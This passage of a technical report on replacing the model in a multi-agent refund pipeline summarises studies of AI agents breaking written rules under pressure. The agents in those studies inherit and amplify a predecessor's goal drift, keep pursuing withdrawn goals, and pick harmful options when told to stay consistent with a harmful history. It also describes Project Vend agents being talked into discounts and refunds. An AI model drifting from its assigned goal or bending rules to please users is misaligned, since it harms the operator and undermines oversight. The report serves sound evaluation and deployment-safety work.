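The new model may repeat an action even when the handoff clearly records it as finished. In 19 of the order tasks, the handoff listed the address update as complete. Six models made 114 attempts from the structured list, and two of them repeated the update. Repeating an address change is harmless, but paying a refund twice loses the shop money. The shop should therefore have the payment tool itself reject a second refund for the same item, even if the new model tries to issue one.

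For the shop, a reasonable policy looks like this:

| What the old model left | What to do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Keep them in fixed fields, with a link to the original message or record | Order number, price, delivery date, the customer's photo |
| Completed actions | Keep them, check them against the system that carried them out, and block repeats in code | A refund already paid |
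| Unfinished drafts | Start again if that is cheap | Half a reply to the customer |
| Reasoning | Leave it out when the new model is stronger, and keep or summarize it when the new model is weaker | The old checker's guess that a receipt was forged |
| General advice | Test it, then keep or delete it | "Ask for the order number first" |

Some items belong in two rows. The old checker's suspicion that a receipt is forged is reasoning, but the receipt's wrong date is a fact, and the new checker should receive the date without the suspicion. KC and Budathoki's structured notes are separated in a similar way, listing the changed files, the test results, what remains uncertain, what to verify and what the next agent may need to undo. The new agent had instructions to treat the notes as evidence to check. Its first prompt was typically about 10,000 characters with these notes, compared with 87,000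 with the full record and 7,200 with neither. The notes still reduced the work needed to continue by 20% to 44%, though they raised the success rate significantly for only one of the three models.

All these experiments used one agent or one conversation at a time. A pipeline has an advantage because its agents already exchange finished results. If the shop changes models after the researcher has sent its findings and before the writer begins, the new writer receives the order details but not the researcher's false starts. Changing models mid-search would expose the new model to all of those false starts, and possibly to the old model's interpretation of the shop's goals. The shop can also avoid a mid-task handoff by finishing open cases on the old model.

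The shared memory needs more care because upgrading only one agent leaves two models writing to the same store. Goyal and Ray recommend recording which model, prompt and embedder produced each part of a store. If the shop labels every note this way, it can later find the notes that a poorly performing model or prompt produced and rebuild them from the original messages.

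## How far the pipeline's goals survive the change of model

An upgraded pipeline may pursue somewhat different goals even if the operator copies every rule, note and prompt into it, because some of the old pipeline's goals were never in those files.

### Where a goal can be kept

The shop wants to guard against fraud. It can keep that goal in several places, and an upgrade does not treat them alike.

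| Place | Example from the shop | What an upgrade does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The checker's job description mentions fraud | Copies it exactly |
| Memory of past decisions | A note that the checker refused a forged receipt in March | Copies it exactly |
| Scaffold rules | Code that sends every refund above $500 to an employee | Copies it exactly |
| The model's trained tendencies | How readily the checker believes a customer who insists | Replaces it |

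Three of these copies are exact, but only the scaffold rule works the same way whichever model is running. The job description and the note have an effect only if the model reads and acts on them, so two models can behave differently given the same text. The shop can't move the whole goal into code, because code can check an amount but not whether a story is believable.

Trained tendencies can outweigh a written rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favored one value over another, then added code comments that argued against it. In one project, the rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated login check, and the comments called this insecure. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often as the work went on, and by the ninth of 12 tasks it broke the rule in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5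 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 did so in only one run. When the researchers reversed the two, so that the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini followed the rule much better.

On a rule about personal data, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 gave way to arguments for privacy, while Grok gave way to arguments against it. Saebo and colleagues tested agents working alone on small projects with artificial either-or rules. Still, an operator who switched between these models while keeping the same rule would have changed how much pressure it could withstand.

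A pipeline's goal also depends on the balance between its agents' roles. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift among several agents as one agent putting its role's objective ahead of the overall task, such as a verifier that accepts only answers beyond doubt. (Goal drift here means a departure from the assigned goal, with or without an upgrade.) If the shop's new checker behaved this way, it would stop nearly all fraud but leave many honest customers unpaid, and nothing in its own instructions would indicate a problem.

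### Three models with identical files

Kang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether state stored outside the model preserves an agent's conduct. They gave three open models, each from a different company, the same description of a compliance-minded assistant. In that description, rules were non-negotiable and pressure was "a signal, not a command." The agent's memory held three occasions when it had refused to cut a corner.

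The agents then faced 96 multiple-choice decisions, built from one scenario in each of 12 regulated domains. Some versions added urgency, pressure from a manager or an argument that the rule didn't apply. In each three-turn run, the researchers first asked how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then presented the scenario, then challenged the agent's choice. Another model scored the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied with the rules.

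Every model answered every item five times under four conditions, which makes 5,760 runs:

- with the files
- with the same files in a fresh session, to measure the noise floor
- without the description and memory, but with the rules for the task
- with an added paragraph telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not.

| Model | Runs with a strong stated commitment | Compliance under pressure | Effect of the description and memory |
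|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Reruns with nothing changed differed by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Replacing one model with another gave these differences:

| Models exchanged | Difference in compliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
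| DeepSeek and Gemma | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

By the researchers' test, two of the three model swaps changed the agent's behavior. An operator who moved from Gemma to GLM would see the rate of violations under pressure roughly double, from 2.9% of runs to 6.2%.

The paragraph about an unchanged identity had no clear effect on any model. Compliance changed by +1.5 points for GLM, −1.4 for Gemma and −0.6 for DeepSeek, all within what chance could produce. This isn't surprising, since the paragraph contains no information about how the old model would have decided a difficult case.

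### How much weight the result can bear

The evidence for drift between these models is weak. Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several pairs at once. Judging by their intervals, the Holm correction described earlier would make the 3.3-point difference borderline significant and the 2.5-point difference not significant. The 96 items also come from only 12 scenarios, so one unusual scenario could influence the totals.

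The evidence that the files affected the models unequally is stronger. They raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but did not raise GLM's, a difference of roughly three standard errors. Gemma went from the least compliant of the three models without the files (91.2%) to the most compliant with them. The benefit was largest when someone argued that the rule didn't apply, at ten points, though that figure comes from a small part of the data. The memory of past refusals may have helped in those cases.

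Files that improve a model's conduct don't necessarily make it behave like its predecessor. Suppose the old agent ran on GLM with the files and complied 93.8% of the time. Gemma's compliance rate would be 2.6 points lower than that without the files and 3.3 points higher with them. The files would make Gemma more compliant but no closer to the agent it replaced, though few operators would complain about this change.

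The models swapped were also from different companies, whereas most upgrades stay within one provider's line of models. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models in one family share conventions that reduce the mismatch when one takes over from another, although only one of their two tests supported this.

The memory files were also artificial. The researchers wrote one set for all the models, so no model had to read memories that another had built up. The shop's memory was built up by the old model, and the effect of passing it on could depend on which model wrote it and which one reads it. Multiple-choice answers may not show changes in how an agent works, and the experiment tested each agent alone. In a pipeline, a checker that complies slightly less often could do little harm or a lot, depending on what the writer sends it.

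### Asking the agent whether it still has the same goals

All three models claimed to be strongly committed to the rules in every run, including the runs without the description and memory. An operator who interviewed the new agent before deployment would therefore have passed every model without learning which one broke the rules twice as often. Kang and colleagues note that their question was general and that a question about a specific policy, which they didn't try, might separate the models better.

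An agent can also describe its goal correctly but fail to pursue it. In one simulated investment fund, an agent running on Qwen3-235B noted that profit was now its only objective and that two of its shares were performing badly, but it kept them because nobody had explicitly ordered it to sell.

An agent's statement about a particular action can be useful because the shop can check it against the action. Saebo and colleagues found that when Grok Code Fast 1 broke the privacy rule, it told the user openly that it was exporting records without anonymizing them. The shop can't check a promise to be careful until a case arises that tests it, and it would learn more by comparing what the old and new pipelines give up to keep the promise in such a case.

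### Taking over from a model that had left its goal

The memory in Kang and colleagues' experiment recorded only good conduct, but in a real pipeline the old model may have drifted from its goal long before the upgrade. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a new model inherits the record of a model that has drifted. The investment fund example comes from their experiment.

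The agent manages the fund's portfolio. Its instructions are to maximize profit and ignore carbon emissions. Each quarter it receives a budget, a list of shares and accurate growth forecasts, along with messages from stakeholders who want greener investments. If it gives way, it receives praise. The researchers measured goal drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

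where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in shares that serve the written goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in shares that work against it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, with $8 million in profitable shares and $2 million in green ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2. A score of 0 means full adherence to the goal and 1 means the agent has abandoned it.

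GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted from its written goal under the pressure. The newer models showed almost no drift in 30 steps when they managed the fund from the start. The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps and continue for ten more, with the same written goal, the old model's messages and the same kind of pressure.

| New model | What it did after the takeover |
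|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift and generally increased it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tended to adopt some of the drift |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning on | Usually recognized the written goal but didn't fully return to it |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 | Returned to the written goal |

A model that resists pressure on its own may still follow a predecessor that gave in to it. An operator who tested Qwen3-235B on fresh cases would have seen it keep to its goal.

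The drift score includes shares that GPT-4o-mini had already bought, until the new model sells them. This can't explain why drift grew under Qwen and Gemini, but it may explain some of the incomplete recoveries. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included money already invested. All the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o-mini record, and results varied widely between runs of the same model.

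Menon and colleagues repeated the test with an agent that orders the queue in a hospital emergency room and found a much weaker effect. Only Qwen kept a notable amount of drift after the takeover. The task may simply be easier, since it amounts to sorting a list. Returning to the written goal also didn't mean behaving well in this test, because the agent's instructions were to put insured patients first whatever their condition, and the "drift" was toward treating the sickest first.

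A record can even keep a model pursuing a goal that the operator has withdrawn. In another test, one model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to tell it to minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximizing profit. With reasoning on, Sonnet usually noticed the new instruction and followed it. If the shop tightens its refund policy on the day of the upgrade, a year of decisions under the old policy may lead the new checker to apply the old policy instead.

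### Loyal to the goal or to the predecessor

These takeovers show the difference between continuing to pursue the stated goal and continuing to do what the old model did. Operators tend to treat the two as the same, and they do match as long as the old model serves the goal well. But if the old model has drifted from the goal, a successor that copies it faithfully will repeat its error.

Suppose the shop's policy requires a photo for every repeat claim, but the old checker began to waive this whenever a customer threatened a bad review. Its memory now contains 40 such payments. A new checker may treat them as the shop's actual policy and keep paying without a photo. If the shop compares the old and new pipelines, it will find no change in behavior and may conclude that the upgrade went well. If the new checker required the photo, the same comparison would make its correct behavior look like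 drift.

The written goal shouldn't always take precedence, though. Some of the 40 payments may have gone to customers whose cameras didn't work, and the old checker's exception may have been sensible even though nobody added it to the policy. The shop has to review the cases and decide which exceptions it wants. It can write the ones it keeps into the instructions, so the new model doesn't have to infer them from precedent.

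### Later tests with newer models

The models in the trading experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models, including several from 2026, a simpler test. Each of 100 scenarios listed three harmful actions already taken, then offered two safe options and two harmful ones. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose a safe option every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful one in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. (Gemini's figure fell to 47% when the researcher changed the order of the options, so some of it reflects a preference for a position in the list.)

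When the prompt also required the model to act consistently with the record, the four models that had always chosen safely chose a harmful option in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The requirement had little effect when the recorded actions were harmless, so the harm came from combining it with a record of harmful actions. Smaller models from the same companies were much less affected. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose a harmful option in 14% of scenarios.

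In one sense the models were following their operator's instructions, and Rodríguez Salgado had turned off their reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. But an operator who wants a smooth upgrade might well write a similar instruction. Kang and colleagues tested a paragraph about unchanged identity that told the agent to follow its principles and its past decisions. It did no clear harm when the agent's memory held three good decisions. Nobody has tested it with a record of bad decisions, so it would be safer for the shop to refer the new model only to the written policy.

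Successors also pick up habits that have nothing to do with harm. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, changed the model partway through series of linked shopping, travel and web-search tasks, where later tasks depended on earlier ones. They measured how far a habit moved toward the old model's:

$$\pi = \frac{v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{new}}}$$

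Here $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ measure the habit when each model works from its own history, and $v_{\text{after}}$ measures it when the new model works from the old model's history. Suppose the shop's old checker opened the order record in 40% of cases, and the new one opens it in 90% when it starts fresh but in only 60% after inheriting the old checker's history. Then $\pi$ is 0.6, which means the new checker has moved 60% of the way from its own habit to the old checker's.

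In the shopping tasks, the larger Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the small Qwen3.5-4B. After it inherited the small model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. Stronger models generally did worse with a weaker model's history than with their own, even in cases where both histories had the same successes and failures. The new model apparently learned from how its predecessor had worked as well as from its results.

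An upgrade therefore replaces the old model's tendencies less completely than the table at the start of this section implies, because traces of them remain in the memory. Summarizing each past session before the change reduced this effect. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the small model, it completed 29.9% of the remaining tasks with summaries and 23.7% with the raw history. When the small model took over from the large one, its score fell from 28.6% with the raw history to 14.7% with summaries, so some inherited habits are worth keeping.

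Choi and colleagues then alternated weak and strong models several times, summarizing only the weaker model's sessions, and only when the stronger model took over. This worked better than passing on the raw history with all four pairs of models they tried. They used open models because the full reasoning of the major closed ones isn't available, and they measured habits and task success rather than goals. But a habit of checking the budget is one way an agent keeps to a goal of not overspending.

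### An AI-run shop whose model changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a real-world example of a business run by several agents whose model changed. It began with one agent, nicknamed Claudius, which ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. It lost money. Anthropic reports that it sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

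In the second phase, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But many other things changed besides the model. Claudius received new instructions, a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Two more agents joined it, a chief executive named Seymour Cash and a maker of custom merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

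This evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from the new models. Anthropic gives no separate figures for before and after either switch, and one of the changes it considers most effective was a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

The clearest evidence that goals survive an upgrade is that Claudius was still too eager to please, and employees could still exploit this. The company suspects that this eagerness comes from training the models to be helpful. If so, it survived two upgrades, despite working against the shop's written aims, because the provider trained each model in a similar way.

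The chief executive's job was partly to restrain this generosity. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents seem to have found other ways to please customers. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. In a refund shop that controls discounts but not store credit, store credit could similarly rise after an upgrade.

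### How an upgrade differs from staff turnover

Anthropic compares procedures like the one for quoting prices to institutional memory, which helps new employees avoid old mistakes. Companies replace their staff all the time and often go on behaving in much the same way, which raises the question of whether a pipeline can do the same when its model is replaced.

Nelson and Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that an organization stores much of its knowledge in routines and preserves those routines largely by carrying them out. Written procedures contain only part of this knowledge. Members also know how to read one another's messages and when to bend a rule, and a firm may lose some of that knowledge when an experienced person leaves. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, likewise distinguish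 a routine as people describe it from the specific ways particular people perform it.

An ordinary company can keep the unwritten part of its goals because staff usually leave a few at a time and the veterans correct the newcomers. If the shop employed four people and one left, the other three could explain to the replacement that "settle complaints quickly" had never meant paying without a photo. A model upgrade can change all four agents overnight, leaving no veterans. The new agents may also share a new tendency because they run on the same model, whereas four new employees would probably differ and might correct one another.

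An operator replacing a model has advantages over a company replacing an employee. The operator can copy the pipeline's instructions and records exactly, while a departing employee's handover notes rarely cover everything. The operator can also run the old and new versions on the same case, whereas an employer can't have two employees each handle the same first meeting with a customer. If the old model is still available, the operator can sometimes restore it and get the same behavior as before.

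Upgrading one agent at a time would look more like normal staff turnover, but the remaining agents won't teach the new one unless the operator arranges it. The nearest equivalent to training by a veteran is the inherited history that Choi and colleagues studied, which passes on bad habits as well as good ones.

### Whether it is still the same group agent

List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can be an agent in its own right. To qualify, it must form something like beliefs and goals and act on them with reasonable consistency. Such a group can survive changes in its membership, as a university or a company does. Its judgments depend on its members' judgments and on how it combines them.

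Their best-known example is a voting puzzle, which a version of the shop with three checkers can reproduce. The shop's policy is to pay a claim only if the item arrived broken and the customer filed the claim in time.

| | Arrived broken? | Claimed in time? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Checker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

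Given the same three opinions, the shop refuses to pay if the scaffold counts votes on whether to pay, but pays if the scaffold counts votes on each condition and then applies the policy. The group's overall view therefore depends partly on the procedure for combining votes.

The case for calling the upgraded pipeline the same agent is that its procedure for combining judgments stays in place, along with its roles, records and stated goals. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of a single agent. It defines the agent by its identity, memory and executable code, treats the model as a replaceable part, and requires that someone with authority approve the successor. On that view, an approved upgrade that preserves the identity, memory and code is a migration of the same agent, much as a company remains the same company after it replaces its staff.

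The case against the goals surviving rests on the checkers' answers. If a new model makes all three checkers answer yes to both questions, the shop pays under either voting method, although its procedure hasn't changed. In a company, a shared way of judging such cases survives because some of the people who hold it stay on. A complete upgrade replaces the model behind every checker, so only what someone wrote in the files remains. Kang and colleagues' results make this loss hard to dismiss, since the same files noticeably influenced one model's conduct but hardly influenced another's. If an agent's goals consist partly in how it resolves conflicts between them, the upgrade may have changed those goals even if the agent's charter and name are the same.

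The right answer depends on why someone is asking. A customer to whom the old pipeline promised $80 is still owed the money, because the shop made the promise through its agents and the shop hasn't changed. For that purpose, it is enough that the pipeline's records and authority carry over. An employee deciding whether to let the pipeline handle large claims unsupervised needs to know whether a year of sound decisions is evidence about the next year. Most of that evidence would still apply if a company lost one of four experienced people, but replacing the model changes all four agents at once, so the evidence carries over only as far as the new pipeline can be shown to decide the same hard cases in the same way.

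## Version pinning, forced retirement, staged rollout and rollback

To compare an old pipeline with a new one, an operator needs access to both models and control over when to switch customers to the new pipeline. Version pinning, which means calling a named model snapshot instead of an alias, gives the operator much of that control, but only until the provider retires the snapshot.

### What pinning fixes and what it leaves open

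With an alias, the provider chooses the day of the upgrade. Google promises two weeks' notice by email, but it clarified in July 2026 that this covers only breaking changes, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation. A new model that approves a few more refunds isn't a breaking change in that sense, so a shop using the alias might get no warning.

Pinning keeps the model the same, but the provider can still change the rest of the service. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated October 21, 2026 removed the temperature setting for every model. Under that version, a request that sets temperature gets an error even if it names an old snapshot. An operator therefore has to pin the API version too.

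OpenAI set November 30, 2026, 11 days before GPT-5's shutdown, as the date it would shut down its service for storing reusable prompts and its evaluation tools. A team that kept its role descriptions or regression suite there had to move them by then, even if its models stayed the same.

Pinning can also make the eventual upgrade larger. Anthropic recommends that users of Claude Opus 4.5 move to Opus 5.5, which skips four Opus releases, so an operator who stayed on 4.5 will get several releases' worth of changes at once. No study discussed here compares one large upgrade with several smaller ones.

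### How much notice providers give

Providers retire models mainly to free capacity. Anthropic says the cost of keeping old models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. The three largest providers each handle retirement differently.

| Provider | Notice it promises | Recent case | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, perhaps two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months | They fail |
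| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | They fail |
| Google | An "earliest" date for some stable models, at least two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 29 days | In recent cases, a newer model answers them |

OpenAI can retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots. These appear to be generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list for the shorter notice. It recommends replacing both with GPT-6 Luna. If the shop's writer ran on GPT-4o and its checker on GPT-4.1, following that recommendation would move both agents to the same model on the same day, and the checker might then miss more of the writer's errors.

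Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it may retire each model, usually a year after release. Claude Haiku 4.5's date was October 15, 2026, but the model was still active in early December.

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google Cloud's two Claude services set their own, and so do other resellers. Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026, that it would retire Claude Opus 4 on June 15. Snowflake set May 1 as the date for its customers, in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. A Snowflake customer who first heard of the retirement from Anthropic had 17 days' notice instead of 62.

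### When another model answers to the old name

Pinning fails when a provider redirects requests for the pinned model to a newer one. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for only eight weeks, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Operators who had pinned the older model got the newer one without changing their code.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how hard it can be to plan around shutdown dates. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown. In May 2026, Google's cloud platform listed October 16 as the earliest date for its own service. In July, two developers in the forum thread *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026) asked for the model to stay available. One reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on an internal benchmark even after changes to the prompts, and the other reported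 the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Google removed the shutdown date in August. On September 18 it restricted the model to existing users but told them it was "not deprecated". On November 2 it deprecated the model, and on December 1 it began sending requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements.

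Whether a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown depends on the application. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that it is worse, because a shutdown at least produces an error. That is probably true for a pipeline that pays refunds, where it is better to stop than to run an untested model, but a tool that summarizes articles is probably more useful with an untested model than with none.

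A reroute can also affect agents unequally. Some settings that Gemini 2.5 accepted cause an error on its replacement. If only the shop's checker used such a setting, its calls would fail while the other three agents kept running on the new model.

A replacement model can behave differently enough to matter even when the request format stays the same. Google plans to route requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon starting December 15, 2026, and warns that Carbon's reasoning may take longer on hard tasks. This can make requests slower and more expensive, so Google advises operators to check their output limits and timeouts.

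### How open-source developers met the deadlines

In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved code changes) that moved an application off a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 concerned something the provider had already shut down.

Two people read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be real migrations, so Kim reweighted the results to account for the false matches. An estimated 82% of migrations (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%) came after the shutdown date, and popular projects did no better than obscure ones.

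Only 40% of the genuine late migrations in the sample were repairs to something in production, so the 82% shouldn't be read as the share of applications that broke. Of the rest, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some of these applications may not have been in use. If the 40% holds for the whole set, about a third of all migrations were late repairs, or somewhat more if some developers didn't mention the failure.

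Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and 89% of migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and about 13% of migrations were late. Kim estimates that making the notice period 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by about three-quarters.

The 13% is probably too low. OpenAI shut the service down on August 26, 2026, and Kim's data end in September, so they cover only about five weeks of late migrations. Across all the retirements, 27% of late fixes arrived within a month. If fixes for the Assistants API arrive at the same pace, the late share will reach 35% to 40%, still far below 89%.

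The length of notice also can't fully explain whether developers migrate on time. They had 183 days to leave one GPT-4 preview model, yet 97% of those migrations were late. Leaving the Assistants API required rewriting code rather than changing a model name, which may have encouraged developers to plan.

Developers had hard-coded the model's name in 94% of migrations, and in 26% they had to change it in three or more files. Some replacement models rejected a setting the old one had accepted, so changing the name wasn't always enough. About 7.5% of the commit messages mentioned changes to such settings.

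In 8% of the genuine migrations, the application had failed silently because its code caught the provider's error and returned a normal-looking result. For example, one dog breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Silent failures can spread further in a pipeline, because the next agent may treat an empty result as a valid answer. If the call that checks a customer's history fails and the scaffold passes along an empty list, the shop's checker will conclude that the customer has never claimed before. It is safer for the scaffold to stop the case and report the error.

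Applications with agents needed larger changes:

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over stored documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Kim classified the applications from their code and didn't separate pipelines from single agents. The applications are also open-source projects, and a company with paying customers may watch deadlines more closely.

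### What companies report

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the application around it.

Among that 47%, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who needed more than a month. Only 13% described it as almost effortless. Performance held steady or improved for 55%. The remaining 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped, or gave up on the swap and restored the old model.

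The 70% and the 55% overlap by at least 25 points, so at least a quarter of these respondents spent weeks on a swap that turned out well. That work may be why it went well.

The survey records impressions, not measurements. Because the 45% combines two answers, it doesn't show how many companies rolled back. VentureBeat didn't ask why companies swapped models or which parts they reworked, so some of the performance drops may have followed a deliberate switch to a cheaper model. The question covered any production system, so the figures for pipelines alone could be higher or lower.

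### Stages of a rollout

A staged rollout gives the new version a growing share of real work, with a check before each increase. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* describes how the software development platform does this for its own AI features. One team adds the new model and checks that the infrastructure supports it. The team responsible for each feature then adjusts the prompts, runs evaluations and puts the model behind a feature flag, a software switch that controls which users get the new version.

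The team turns the flag on for a small percentage of users, watches the results and gradually raises the percentage. If something goes wrong, it turns the flag off. Flags can also control prompts. For the move from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, GitLab's guide calls for a new prompt version with a flag, so that each model can run with the prompt written for it.

GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider and one to two months for a complex migration. It aims to finish two to four weeks before the old model's retirement date. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would therefore leave 32 to 46 days for the work, which is enough for a simple update but may not be enough for a complex migration.

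For the refund shop, with 2,000 cases a day, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Cases for the new pipeline | Who its mistakes can affect | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline suite | The 200 stored cases, with repeats | Nobody | It meets the criteria the shop wrote beforehand |
| Shadow run | Copies of 500 live cases | Nobody | Staff have explained the important differences between the two pipelines' decisions |
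| Small share | 5% of live cases, or 100 a day | A few customers | At least 250 graded cases show no significant fall |
| Expansion | 25%, then 50%, then all | More customers | Each step has lasted long enough for complaints to arrive |

In a shadow run, the old pipeline serves the customer while the new one works on a copy of the case. The scaffold lets the new agents read records but intercepts any action that would have an effect outside the test. When the new checker calls the payment tool, the scaffold records the call and returns a simulated confirmation instead of making the payment.

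Shadow runs are harder to set up for agents than for a model that gives a single answer. If the old pipeline has already paid the refund, the new pipeline's researcher agent may find the payment in the order record and recommend refusing the claim. The shop can prevent this by giving the new pipeline the records as they stood when the claim arrived and its own copy of the memory to write to.

A shadow run also can't continue past the first real reply. If the new writer asks for a photo and the old one didn't, the customer never sees the request and won't send one. The shop can still count how often the new pipeline asks, but it needs live cases to learn what happens next.

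Before the first live case, the shop should also write down what would make it stop the rollout. Some events, such as a second refund for the same item, justify stopping at once. For gradual changes, it needs a statistical rule.

### How long the small share has to run

Suppose the old pipeline gets 90% of cases right and the shop wants to notice a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The old pipeline still handles 1,900 cases a day, so the shop can treat its success rate as known. The number of new-version runs it needs is

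$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 252$$

At 100 runs a day, that takes two and a half days.

Rare failures take far longer to find. If the new pipeline pays a forged claim for a large sum once in 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.999^n$. For that chance to reach 95%, the shop needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

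or about 30 days. If 250 runs pass without such a failure, the shop can rule out only a rate above about 1.2%. After full rollout, a one-in-1,000 failure would happen twice a day.

The shop could shorten the wait by moving to 25% of traffic once the first 250 cases look good, since 3,000 runs would then take six days. It could also run 3,000 shadow cases, which would put no customer at risk but cost $15,000 to $45,000 at Bhardwaj's estimated price per run for complex agents. Either way, it still needs to cap payments in code, because no affordable test rules out a rare failure entirely.

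Starting with a small share helps because bad results take time to surface. These calculations assume instead that the shop learns each result immediately. In that case, a full rollout would produce the same 250 cases in three hours and harm about as many customers.

If wrong decisions take three days to come to light, a new pipeline running on 5% of traffic handles about 550 cases before the shop can act, and the five-point fall produces about 28 extra mistakes. With a full rollout, it handles about 6,250 cases and makes more than 300 extra mistakes. Staff can also shorten the delay by checking the 100 new-version cases each day.

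Checking the results every day also creates more chances of a false alarm. The sequential test described earlier allows for this. With the error rates used here, each failure adds 0.405 to the score and each success subtracts 0.057. The shop stops the rollout if the score reaches 2.77 and moves to the next stage if it falls to −1.56. On average, the test takes about 125 runs if nothing has changed and 155 if the success rate has fallen to 85%, compared with 252 for the fixed test.

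### Cases that are open on the day of the switch

A refund case may stay open for weeks while the shop waits for a photo. The simplest policy is to finish each case on the version it started on and use the new version only for new cases. Anthropic uses a similar method for its multi-agent research system. Its agents may be at any point in their work when an update arrives, so the company runs both versions at once and gradually shifts traffic from the old to the new. Anthropic's description of this method covers updates in general and includes no results for a change of model.

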